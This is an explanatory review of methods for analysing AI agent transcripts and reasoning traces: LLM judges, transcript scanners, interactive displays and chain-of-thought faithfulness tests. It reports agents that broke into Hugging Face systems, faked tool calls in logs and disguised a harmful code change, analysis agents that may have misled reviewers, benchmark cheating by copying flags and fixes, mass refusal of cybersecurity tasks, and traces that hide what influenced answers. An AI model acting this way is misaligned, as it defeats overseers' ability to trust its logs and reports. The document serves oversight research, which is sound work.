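Evaluators therefore use a second language model, often called a judge, to label and summarise the transcript. This saves reading, but the reviewer then has to check the judge's output, which may sound more certain than it should and contain mistakes that are hard to spot. The analyst also has to choose the judge, its instructions and the unit it labels (such as a single tool call or a whole stretch of work), and different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. Pilditch and colleagues worry about "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

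### One axis for records and labels

Transect works in five stages:

1. Ingest converts the log to a standard format and numbers the agent's outputs. Each output is one turn.
2. Select picks the task and the attempts to analyse.
3. Scan runs small programs, called scanners, over the transcript.
4. Store puts the scanners' results into tables.
5. Render turns the tables into a report and links the results to the turns they came from.

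Unless the user chooses an attempt, Transect's second stage analyses the earliest successful one, if any succeeded. This default could mislead someone investigating failures.

Structural scanners supply the recorded facts, such as token counts, messages from people, and context compactions, where software condensed the conversation because it had grown too long for the model. Judged scanners supply the judged labels, from a list the user has written for that kind of task. Using the same list for every run makes runs easier to compare. The built-in scanners add "none of the above" to the list, because a judge forced to choose among unsuitable labels may choose the same wrong one every time.

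All these results appear on one axis, numbered by turn. A reviewer might notice that the agent changed activity just after a compaction and open those turns to see whether it had lost track of something. The axis shows order but not time, so neighbouring turns could be seconds or hours apart. It also can't show whether two sub-agents were working at the same time.

The coloured band of activities can look better supported than it is. By default, the built-in scanner for phases of work gives the judge at most 300 characters of each message. Some turns have a label although no judge read them, and the tables record which ones. A model also writes a headline and a short summary for each phase, and even perfect agreement about the labels would not show that this text is accurate.

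### One research run

The research run was a single attempt by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received a brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce a finished manuscript of its own. It had to find a way to detect, without access to the correct answers, when changes in incoming data would make a certain kind of classification model less accurate. A person was available by chat to fix operational problems but did not direct the research. The main agent, or orchestrator, produced 580 outputs and started sub-agents 79 times. The sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens.

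For this study, Pilditch and colleagues wrote their own scanners, which gave the judge the full text of each output and a few of its neighbours. The judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each output five times as one of ten research activities or "Other", and the display shows the most common label. A grey strip underneath shows the share of pairs of passes that disagreed. If four passes chose "Debugging" and one chose "Reflecting", four of the ten pairs would differ. All five passes agreed on 474 outputs, or 81.7%.

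The timeline opens with a long stretch of operational work, during which the person mostly helped the agent get permissions for its tools. In the middle, the agent alternates between building tests and running them. The last part is mainly drafting and self-review. Only two of the 580 outputs are labelled "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting" and 27 for "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the orchestrator planned theoretical results for a method it had already proposed and handed the work to a sub-agent.

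Pilditch and colleagues offer two explanations: the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the scanner may have missed some because each output gets only one label, even if it does several things. For example, an output that spends a page interpreting a result and suggests a new idea in its last sentence would probably be labelled "Evidence interpretation". A third possible explanation is that the labels cover only the orchestrator's outputs, so they leave out any ideas from the sub-agents, which did most of the work.

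The token counts seem to support the first explanation. Transect counts "new-work" tokens, which include both text that a model newly took in and text it wrote. The total is 14.5 million, counted separately from the almost 13 million tokens generated. Self-review took 7.8 million new-work tokens and writing the manuscript took 2.9 million, together about three-quarters of the total. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000, or 0.15%.

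The token count is weaker support than it looks, because Transect assigns tokens to activities using labels from the same judge. If the judge mislabelled the ideas, the count would be wrong too. Ideas can also be short, so few tokens doesn't necessarily mean few ideas. The people who ran the original evaluation provide somewhat better support. They observed that their agents wrote papers with very thorough negative findings rather than new ideas.

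Readers may also mistake events that are close together on the shared axis for cause and effect. For example, a new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the person's 57 messages, but this does not show that the messages redirected the agent. The run had 129 phases, so a new one began every four or five outputs on average. If the changes had been spread evenly, more than half of the messages would have had one within three steps by chance. Pilditch and colleagues report only the message counts and claim no effect.

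One of the most useful findings came from a reference check that didn't depend on the judge's labels. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries of scholarly work for the references in the manuscript and in the human paper behind the brief.

| | Agent's manuscript | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| References | 46 | 69 |
| Verified in a registry | 20 | 60 |
| Title match only | 8 | 5 |
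| Unconfirmed | 18 | 4 |

A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, since registries are incomplete. But 18 missing out of 46 is a lot, and a reviewer can check those 18 by hand.

### Which agent used whose work?

With so much delegation, a reviewer also needs to know how work passed between agents. Pilditch and colleagues added a structural scanner that looks for cases where one agent read a file another had written, which are similar to links in a data-flow graph. It found 922 such accesses, two-thirds of them to files in the manuscript's folder.

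Pilditch and colleagues then tried to work out the purpose of each access. Simple rules settled 150 cases and the judge labelled 214, which left 558, or about 61%, with no clear purpose. They suggest that better logs would help, for instance by recording what each read returned and which version of the file it came from.

Even a clear purpose for reading something doesn't show that an agent used what it read. In one case, a sub-agent had instructions to fix five major and four minor problems from a review of the manuscript, and it opened the review. The judge labelled this "responding to assessment" in all five passes, which is very plausible. But a reviewer would have to look at the sub-agent's later edits to find out whether it fixed anything.

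### Consistent labels can be wrong

Having a judge label the same outputs repeatedly can show that it is reliable, but not that its labels are valid. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 20 of which propose a new idea, and two judges each label all 100 five times.

The first judge marks an output as a new idea only if it contains the word "hypothesis". Its five passes agree on all 100 outputs, but it misses 18 of the 20 new ideas because only two contain that word.

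The second judge is less consistent. On each pass it has an 80% chance of recognising a real idea and a 5% chance of mistaking something else for one. If its errors are independent between passes, all five passes will agree on only about 68 outputs. Yet a majority vote over those passes will find about 19 of the 20 ideas and rarely produce a false positive, so choosing the judge whose passes agree more often would be a mistake.

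Voting reduces the second judge's errors because they are random, but not the first judge's, which are the same every time. Using several different models may help, but they can also share a misunderstanding. Transect can also have a model review some of the labels, but this isn't an independent check because the reviewing model sees the original answer.

Transect warns the user if average agreement between repeated passes is below 80% or above 95%. The user can also replace the category names with neutral codes, keep the definitions, and rerun the judge. If many labels change, the judge may have been relying on the names more than on the definitions. A judge could pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it misread the definitions the same way both times.

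In the research run, the judge was the same model as the agent. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. This bias may not have affected the activity labels, which describe the work without grading it. But if Claude tends to write about new ideas as though it were only reflecting on old ones, another copy of Claude may well read the new ideas that way too.

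### Checking a scanner against people

Transect is built on Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for running scanners over thousands of transcripts. Inspect Scout's ready-made scanners check for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

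Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing transcripts. Analysts decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts and read some of them. They then turn the question into specific signs to look for, build a scanner to detect those signs, and validate it before using the results. Their worked example is a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests. The first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals worded differently. The next version used a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of labelling the transcript, so the team clarified its instructions.

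To validate the scanner, the team compared its output with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. It chose the correct one of four categories 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it's unclear which model achieved this. After reviewing the results, the team broadened the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same validation set. A fair test of the new definition would need transcripts that weren't used to write it.

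Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, but experts might disagree about what counts as a hypothesis. For subjective labels like this, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who ideally haven't seen the scanner's answers. They also recommend checking cases the scanner did not flag. For the research run, this would mean having experts read a sample of the 578 outputs not labelled "Hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues have not done this, so they can't say which of their two explanations is right.

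Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer. This matters because long transcripts are the hardest for people to read themselves.

### When transcripts change the meaning of a score

Reviewing transcripts has changed how evaluators interpret some test results. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In these tasks, an agent has to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag.

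A plot of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, which UK AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered with the tool for submitting flags. B4 had called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

B4 did not try the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its score did not reliably measure its ability. For example, a model that solves the task in 35 of 100 runs and refuses in 30 has solved half of the 70 it tried. Even that figure could overstate the model's ability if it mostly refused the hard tasks.

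UK AISI found the problem without a judge, by counting messages and reading some of them. It also used a language model to tag individual messages in some of the transcripts, such as those claiming a task was impossible. It did not validate these tags, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, revealed that agents in a set of computing tasks called InterCode were trying to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had partly measured how well the environment was set up.

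Docent uses language models to help a user search a collection of transcripts and ask questions about it, which probably suits a reviewer who doesn't yet know what is wrong. Transect applies a fixed set of labels, so it is better suited to asking the same question about many runs. Inspect Scout provides the parts for building simple searches or judged scanners. All three can save a reviewer from reading everything, but the reviewer still has to confirm the tools' findings.

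Scores can also be too high. CAISI found that an agent had solved some challenges in Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks, by finding the flags or published walkthroughs online. CAISI also looked for cheating on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Newer versions of that software already contain the fixes, and CAISI had given the agents internet access to install packages, so an agent could copy a fix and pass without showing that it could write one.

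### METR's review of 1,300 transcripts

The largest of these reviews followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

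The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the models' full reasoning traces. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board. Much of their work was tracing messages back to the agents that had written and read them.

The researchers gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed many sub-agents, sorted messages into categories, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the researchers to read. They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and by the end they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. METR thinks people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

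The researchers first checked how complete their records were by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

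In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. No scanner for "recorded facts" is designed to handle this. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign of subtler or larger tampering but can't rule it out.

The analysis was harder to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often difficult to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain and says it had to rely substantially on the agents' conclusions. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

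The analysis agents may also have been biased. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR also could not rule out that it had sometimes misled the researchers on purpose.

In one case, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a description that made it look innocent. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both agents understated the deception, so the second review made the first agent's error look more reasonable.

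## Do these displays help people find and correct errors?

The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts relied on reports written by other agents and didn't always notice the mistakes in them. A person looking at a display of a single trace also depends on software, and several research groups have tested such displays. In the best result so far, students found planted errors in short arithmetic solutions more often with an interactive display than with plain text. For long traces and whole runs, most of the evidence is about how useful people felt a display was rather than how many errors they found.

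### ReTrace made traces easier to read

Felder and colleagues tested ReTrace on 18 people from a university mailing list, 11 of them in computer science or engineering. Each person examined three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text, one as coloured blocks and one as a timeline. The problems were an arithmetic problem about clips sold in two months, a puzzle about which of four neighbours reads which kind of book, and a history question that only requires subtracting 1410 from 1422.

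| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (median, 0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Error in estimating the share of verification (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
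| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

People found the displays more comfortable than plain text. The timeline was significantly easier, the blocks involved a significantly lower workload, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the displays. But they didn't finish significantly faster, perhaps because opening boxes took up the time they saved on scrolling.

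The improvement in people's summaries is harder to interpret. Two researchers scored the summaries without knowing which display each person had used, but every box in ReTrace already contains a summary by Gemini, so people could score well by rewording Gemini's account. They could just as easily repeat its mistakes. For example, someone who trusted the labels on the wallet trace would report two corrections that never happened.

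The largest gain was in estimating the share of verification. Both displays gave this percentage, so the gain mostly shows that people can read a displayed number. The shares for two of the traces were 65.3% and 88.3%, and anyone who copied either figure as a whole number was off by 0.3 points, the same as the median error. People with plain text had to estimate a quantity that depends on line breaks and Gemini's labels, which they couldn't be expected to guess.

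ReTrace didn't reliably help people find a particular step. People did slightly better with the blocks than with plain text and slightly worse with the timeline, but with 18 people, both differences could be due to chance. Four people using the displays chose a much earlier step than the expected one. One of them explained that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of its second phase. That reading of the traces is perceptive, so the scores may understate what these people understood.

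The study also can't show whether the displays help people judge answers, because 17 of the 18 people given plain text were already right. The questions were easy enough to solve without reading the trace.

More worryingly, the tidy layout of the blocks may have made the reasoning look better. People rated the logical soundness of the same underlying traces from 1 to 5, and the median was 5 with the blocks and 4 with plain text. Felder and colleagues don't report this difference as significant.

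### Finding planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested error finding directly. (They are not the group behind Landscape of Thoughts.) They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who had answered unusually quickly or slowly. Each of the other 125 checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats:

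- Plain text gives the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and back.
- Interactive code writes each step as a line of a simple program and lists the current value of each variable.
- The interactive graph draws quantities as nodes and the operations that connect them as edges.

The three interactive formats also put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

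The errors came from an existing dataset that labels the faulty step in each solution and includes nine kinds of error, such as wrong operators, missing steps and failed unit conversions. One of the study's problems asks for the area in square feet of a floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The sides are 5 feet and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A faulty solution might convert the 60-inch side to 6 feet and get 60 square feet, even though every later step is correct.

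Each student saw nine wrong solutions, one for each kind of error, and one correct solution. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, entered the step where it went wrong.

| | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
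| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is a poor measure of careful reading. A student who called every solution wrong without looking would have scored 90%, the same as a student who found eight of the nine errors and accepted the correct solution. That score is higher than the average for any format.

Only one of the ten solutions was correct, so false alarms could affect only a tenth of a student's score. With about 31 students per format, each format had only about 31 chances for a false alarm, so any estimate of the false-alarm rate would be very rough. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and argue that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which might have tired the students. But they could have kept to ten by giving each student five of the nine kinds of error and five correct solutions.

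The second column is more convincing because students can't identify the wrong step just by being suspicious of everything. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students with the graph scored 19 points higher than students with plain text, and all three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text.

The paper gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The evidence for the displays comes from the comparisons between pairs of formats, which have their own figures. Those comparisons show no significant difference in time.

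### Did the graph help, or the interactivity?

Most of the improvement didn't require a graph. For verdicts, the graph was 12 points better than plain text, and interactive text was 7 points better. For finding the faulty step, the leads were 19 and 13 points. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another in verdicts. The graph may have improved results further, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

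It doesn't establish that interactivity was responsible either, because the interactive formats also differed in other ways. Someone checking the tile problem could see "6 inches" in the number summary next to the solution and catch a wrong value without pressing a button. To separate these effects, researchers would need at least two more groups: one with a static graph, and one with plain text plus the colours and the summary.

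Zhou and colleagues asked students about the individual features, but their answers are weak evidence of whether those features help people find errors. For example, 97% of the students with the graph were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time. That figure includes students who were indifferent, and liking a feature doesn't show that it helped.

The undergraduates could also solve these problems themselves, since the problems are meant for children. Zhou and colleagues compare the students to programmers reviewing a colleague's code, which is reasonable when the reviewer could have done the work. But people often give a task to an agent because they can't do it or don't have time. The buyer who asked for shipping charges doesn't know what they should be, so she won't recognize a wrong charge however the steps are arranged.

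### Finding errors in longer traces

Chen and colleagues tried ReasonDiag on traces that are much harder to check. Sixteen people from a local university examined two faulty traces, a 97-step trace for an arithmetic problem and another for the question about the Yankee's at bats. They had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the error and explain it.

For example, a mathematics student started from the final answer to the arithmetic problem, which the display had marked as depending on an error, and followed the red path back to the error. The model had to borrow from the thousands digit in a subtraction but never reduced that digit. She could confirm this by comparing one step with the problem statement.

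Another participant used the graph of the baseball trace to find a missing comparison. The graph contained a group of facts about possible players that had no connection to the answer. When he opened the branch about one of these players, Roy White, he found that the model had collected the facts and then dropped White without making the comparison. A reader could easily overlook this omission in a long text, since no sentence in it is wrong.

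These are two selected cases, and the results for the whole group are ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated ReasonDiag 6.25 for locating errors, 6.00 for judging correctness and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Nobody did the tasks with another display, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors people found. Their claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text therefore depends on people's impressions.

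Participants could diagnose factual errors immediately because the display showed the evidence against the claim. Logical errors took longer, and one participant said that finding the cause still required a "fair amount of reasoning". The display can help someone find a suspicious step, but they still have to work out whether it follows from the earlier ones.

The ratings also don't show how people responded to false alarms. About seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags are false in an average trace. Someone who believed them all would reject a lot of sound reasoning, but might still give the display the highest rating for locating errors.

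### What is over-reliance, and how can a study measure it?

A good display reduces both over-reliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Reasoning* that in many settings the mere presence of an explanation can increase people's trust, which leads some of them to accept wrong answers. A display of a model's reasoning could have the same effect, especially if it looks orderly and people rarely open its boxes.

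To measure over-reliance, researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers and report the results separately. Suppose that people with plain text accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With a new display they accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so they now catch fewer errors. The overall score depends on the mix of answers in the test:

| | Plain text | New display |
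|---|---|---|
| Test with 90% right answers | 78% correct verdicts | 90% correct verdicts |
| Test with 10% right answers | 62% correct verdicts | 46% correct verdicts |

The same display looks like a clear improvement in one test and a clear failure in the other, although people behave identically in both. In each case, the two acceptance rates would show that the display made people more trusting of everything.

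Zhou and colleagues claim that their interactive formats promote more appropriate reliance, because students caught more errors with them. But appropriate reliance also requires accepting reasoning that is correct. Students who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more errors, although suspicion alone would not explain why the students in the study were better at finding the faulty step.

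A display's effect on reliance may also depend on the task. The Graphionale maps helped on verbal problems but were harmful on visual ones.

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring what they accept from it, but their answers can differ from their behavior. A buyer may say she is wary of the agent and still place the order it recommends. A better test is to have her choose a supplier first, then show her the agent's recommendation and record whether she changes her choice. If she often changes from a right choice to a wrong one, she is relying on the agent too much.

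Making people commit to their own answer first can also reduce over-reliance. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interruption at the moment of decision that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. It takes extra effort, which people may resent when most recommendations are right.

Experiments probably underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. The students who checked the mathematics solutions knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. In a study of 16 regular chatbot users by Pang and colleagues, 11 said they rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning, so a display can't help them find an error unless something prompts them to open it.

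### Letting people edit the reasoning

Some displays let people edit the reasoning they see and have the software continue from the edited version. These systems differ in what people can edit and what the software reruns.

| | What a person can change | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Hippo | Parts of a reasoning trace, by adding, editing, deleting or regenerating them | The model writes a new answer from the edited reasoning |
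| Vis-CoT | Steps of a reasoning trace, by removing them or adding new ones | The model continues reasoning from the last accepted step |
| AGDebugger | Messages between agents | The whole team continues from the edited message |

Hippo, Pang and colleagues' system, starts from a DeepSeek-R1 trace. A second model, GPT-4o, arranges the trace as a tree of topics and marks places where the reasoning needs information from the user, such as an unknown budget. The display pauses at those places and prompts the user for the information. When the user finishes editing, the software replaces DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning with the edited text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a new answer.

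Each of the 16 people in the study used Hippo for one ethical dilemma and ordinary reasoning text for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Participants could also edit the ordinary text, which makes the comparison much fairer than one with read-only text.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave higher average ratings with Hippo than with text for control over the reasoning (5.75 against 4.19), making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19), awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69) and confidence in their decision (6.06 against 5.06). Pang and colleagues compared nine ratings and do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction, only the results for control and making sense would remain significant.

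The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the study can't show whether people found more errors or whether their extra confidence was justified. After using Hippo, seven people said they read the final answer more cautiously, seven said less cautiously, and two reported no change. One of the less cautious explained that they trusted the answer to reflect their own feedback. That trust is understandable, but an answer may seem more convincing to a user because it reflects their own mistaken belief.

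People rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them to. With ordinary text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they could edit it but didn't know where to start. All 16 responded when Hippo paused to request feedback. But GPT-4o chooses where to pause based on uncertainty and personal preferences. If a trace stated a wrong shipping charge with no sign of doubt, nothing in particular would make Hippo pause there.

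### Where does Vis-CoT's gain come from?

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) report in *Vis-CoT* that letting people correct a graph of a model's reasoning raised the accuracy of its final answers by up to 24 percentage points over non-interactive methods. Their tests included school mathematics problems and yes-no questions from StrategyQA.

A person can flag a step in the graph as doubtful without removing it, prune a step and everything that follows from it, or graft on a new step that they have written. The software then sends the accepted steps, including any new one, to the model, which continues from there. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the answer.

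Suppose a trace about the two suppliers swaps their shipping charges, giving totals of $495 for A and $440 for B, and recommends B. A buyer who knows the real charges prunes the wrong step and grafts "A charges $60 and B charges $95". The model recalculates the totals as $460 and $475 and recommends A. The answer is right because she supplied the real charges. The graph made them convenient to enter, but she could have typed the same sentence into a chat.

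The graph also contains less information than it seems to. Pather and colleagues define an edge as a logical consequence, but for an ordinary trace the software links each step to the next, so the graph shows no more than a numbered list would. Pruning step 3 of 10 also removes steps 4 to 10, even those that didn't depend on step 3.

Each node has a confidence score, which could direct people to weak steps. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in that step:

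c = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

For a step of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is about −0.51, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. The score measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a false charge copied accurately from a note could score much higher than an unusual but correct observation.

Even without a graph, human corrections could raise accuracy by 24 percentage points. For example, a model might answer 70% of yes-no questions correctly. A person who knows many of the answers could, without looking at the model's reasoning, object to 80% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If the model switches its answer each time she asks it to try again, its accuracy rises to 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 94%.

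The 24-point difference is between Vis-CoT and methods that did not let people intervene, so it combines the effects of the graph, the corrections and the extra attempts. Human corrections seem likely to account for most of it, since graphing an ordinary trace adds little to a list. A fair test would give a second group a plain numbered list with the same tools and number of attempts. It would also record how many questions people could answer without the model, because if they do at least as well alone, the combined system has not reduced their errors.

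### Editing a run and starting it again

Epperson and colleagues designed AGDebugger for developers who want to correct a team of agents partway through a task. Before each message, the software saves the agents' state, including things their actions may have changed, such as the page open in a browser. A developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the team continue from there. An overview of the conversation shows the edits.

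Returning to an earlier point in an agent's run is harder than editing a reasoning trace, because a run also affects the world outside the model. The software can restore a browser to an earlier page, but it can't take back an email or cancel an order with a supplier. If a user goes back to a point before the agent ordered 100 parts, the parts will still be on the way, but the agent will have no record of buying them.

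In a two-part study, fourteen people first used AGDebugger to work out where a team of agents had gone wrong, then edited messages to steer the team towards a correct answer. Most of their edits gave more detailed instructions, simplified an agent's task, or changed the team's plan. For the question about presidents' birthplaces, for instance, a developer might tell the agents to list every birthplace with its longitude before comparing them.

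Epperson and colleagues conclude that the tool supported this kind of steering and that being able to go back and edit messages is important for debugging. They also list an open problem: how to tell whether an edit had any effect. A team of agents can behave differently each time it runs, so a success after an edit may be luck. For example, if a team solves a task in 20% of its runs, three more runs without edits have a 49% chance of including at least one success.

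The two tasks chosen were ones that the agent team consistently failed, which makes luck a less likely explanation for any success. A developer working on an ordinary fault often won't know how frequently it occurs. She would need to run the team from the same saved point several times with the original message and several times with the edited one, then compare the success rates. Even a reliable improvement only fixes the run from that message onwards, so she still has to change the agents' instructions or code to prevent the same failure in the next run.

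## Does the displayed reasoning match what produced the answer?

A person who corrects a step in Vis-CoT or Hippo and gets a better answer knows that the model responded to the correction, but not whether the original steps were the reason for the original answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a trace as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition taken from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

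A trace can also be correct, meaning that its steps and answer are right, or plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing. Neither quality guarantees faithfulness, and a faithful trace can lack either one. Here are three traces that a model might write in the supplier example:

| Trace | What determined the answer | Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A costs $460 and B costs $475, so choose A." | The instruction named A first | Yes | Yes | No |
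| "A costs $495 and B costs $440, so choose B." | These totals, from swapped shipping charges | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A comes first in the list, so choose A." | The instruction named A first | Right answer, bad reason | No | Yes |

An inspector sees only the first column. She can check the sums and judge whether the reasons are good, but the trace in the first row would pass both checks. Researchers have to change something and run the model again to find out what determined an answer.

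### Planting a hint

The hint test gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

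Suppose the hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the traces for 12 of those 30 answers acknowledge the hint. The faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 traces don't count, even if some mention the professor, because there is no evidence that the hint changed their answers.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) then tested models trained to reason. Young reports that in cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

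Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning traces for 7,161 of them (69.7%) included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged by model from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly double the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025. Chua and Evans (2025) got 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* Much of the increase may come from differences between the tests. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and perhaps an updated version of the model explain the gap. Comparisons within one study are safer. In Chua and Evans's test, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, so the training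 does seem to help.

The results also depend on the judge. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young didn't label any cases by hand, so there is no way to tell which figure is more accurate.

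The rate at which traces included an acknowledgment of the hint also varied widely by type of hint. Among effective hints, it was 79.4% for those that supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The lower rates are a problem for ordinary users, who often tell a model what they or somebody else already thinks but rarely give it a stolen answer key.

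A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of its faithfulness. Without hints, Qwen3.5-27B answered 84.6% of Young's questions correctly and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think answered 73.3%, but OLMo's faithfulness rate was higher, at 81.0% compared with 68.3% for Qwen.

People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and omit most of the trace, though readers miss the same information either way.

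Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. A model might answer "yes" both to "Is A cheaper than B?" and to "Is B cheaper than A?", with a different argument each time. One such pair could be a mistake, but if the model does this across many pairs, it probably settles on "yes" first and then generates an argument for it.

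*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper replaces each trace that failed the test with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful because the model was using it.

This shows that the trace mattered, but an inspector usually wants to know more. Suppose the hint led the model to write a wrong multiplication, which led to the wrong answer. The trace determined the answer, but a reader would blame bad arithmetic for an error that the hint caused.

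### Cutting the trace short or adding a mistake

Lanham and colleagues devised several alterations of this kind. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a 175-billion-parameter model that predates reasoning models.

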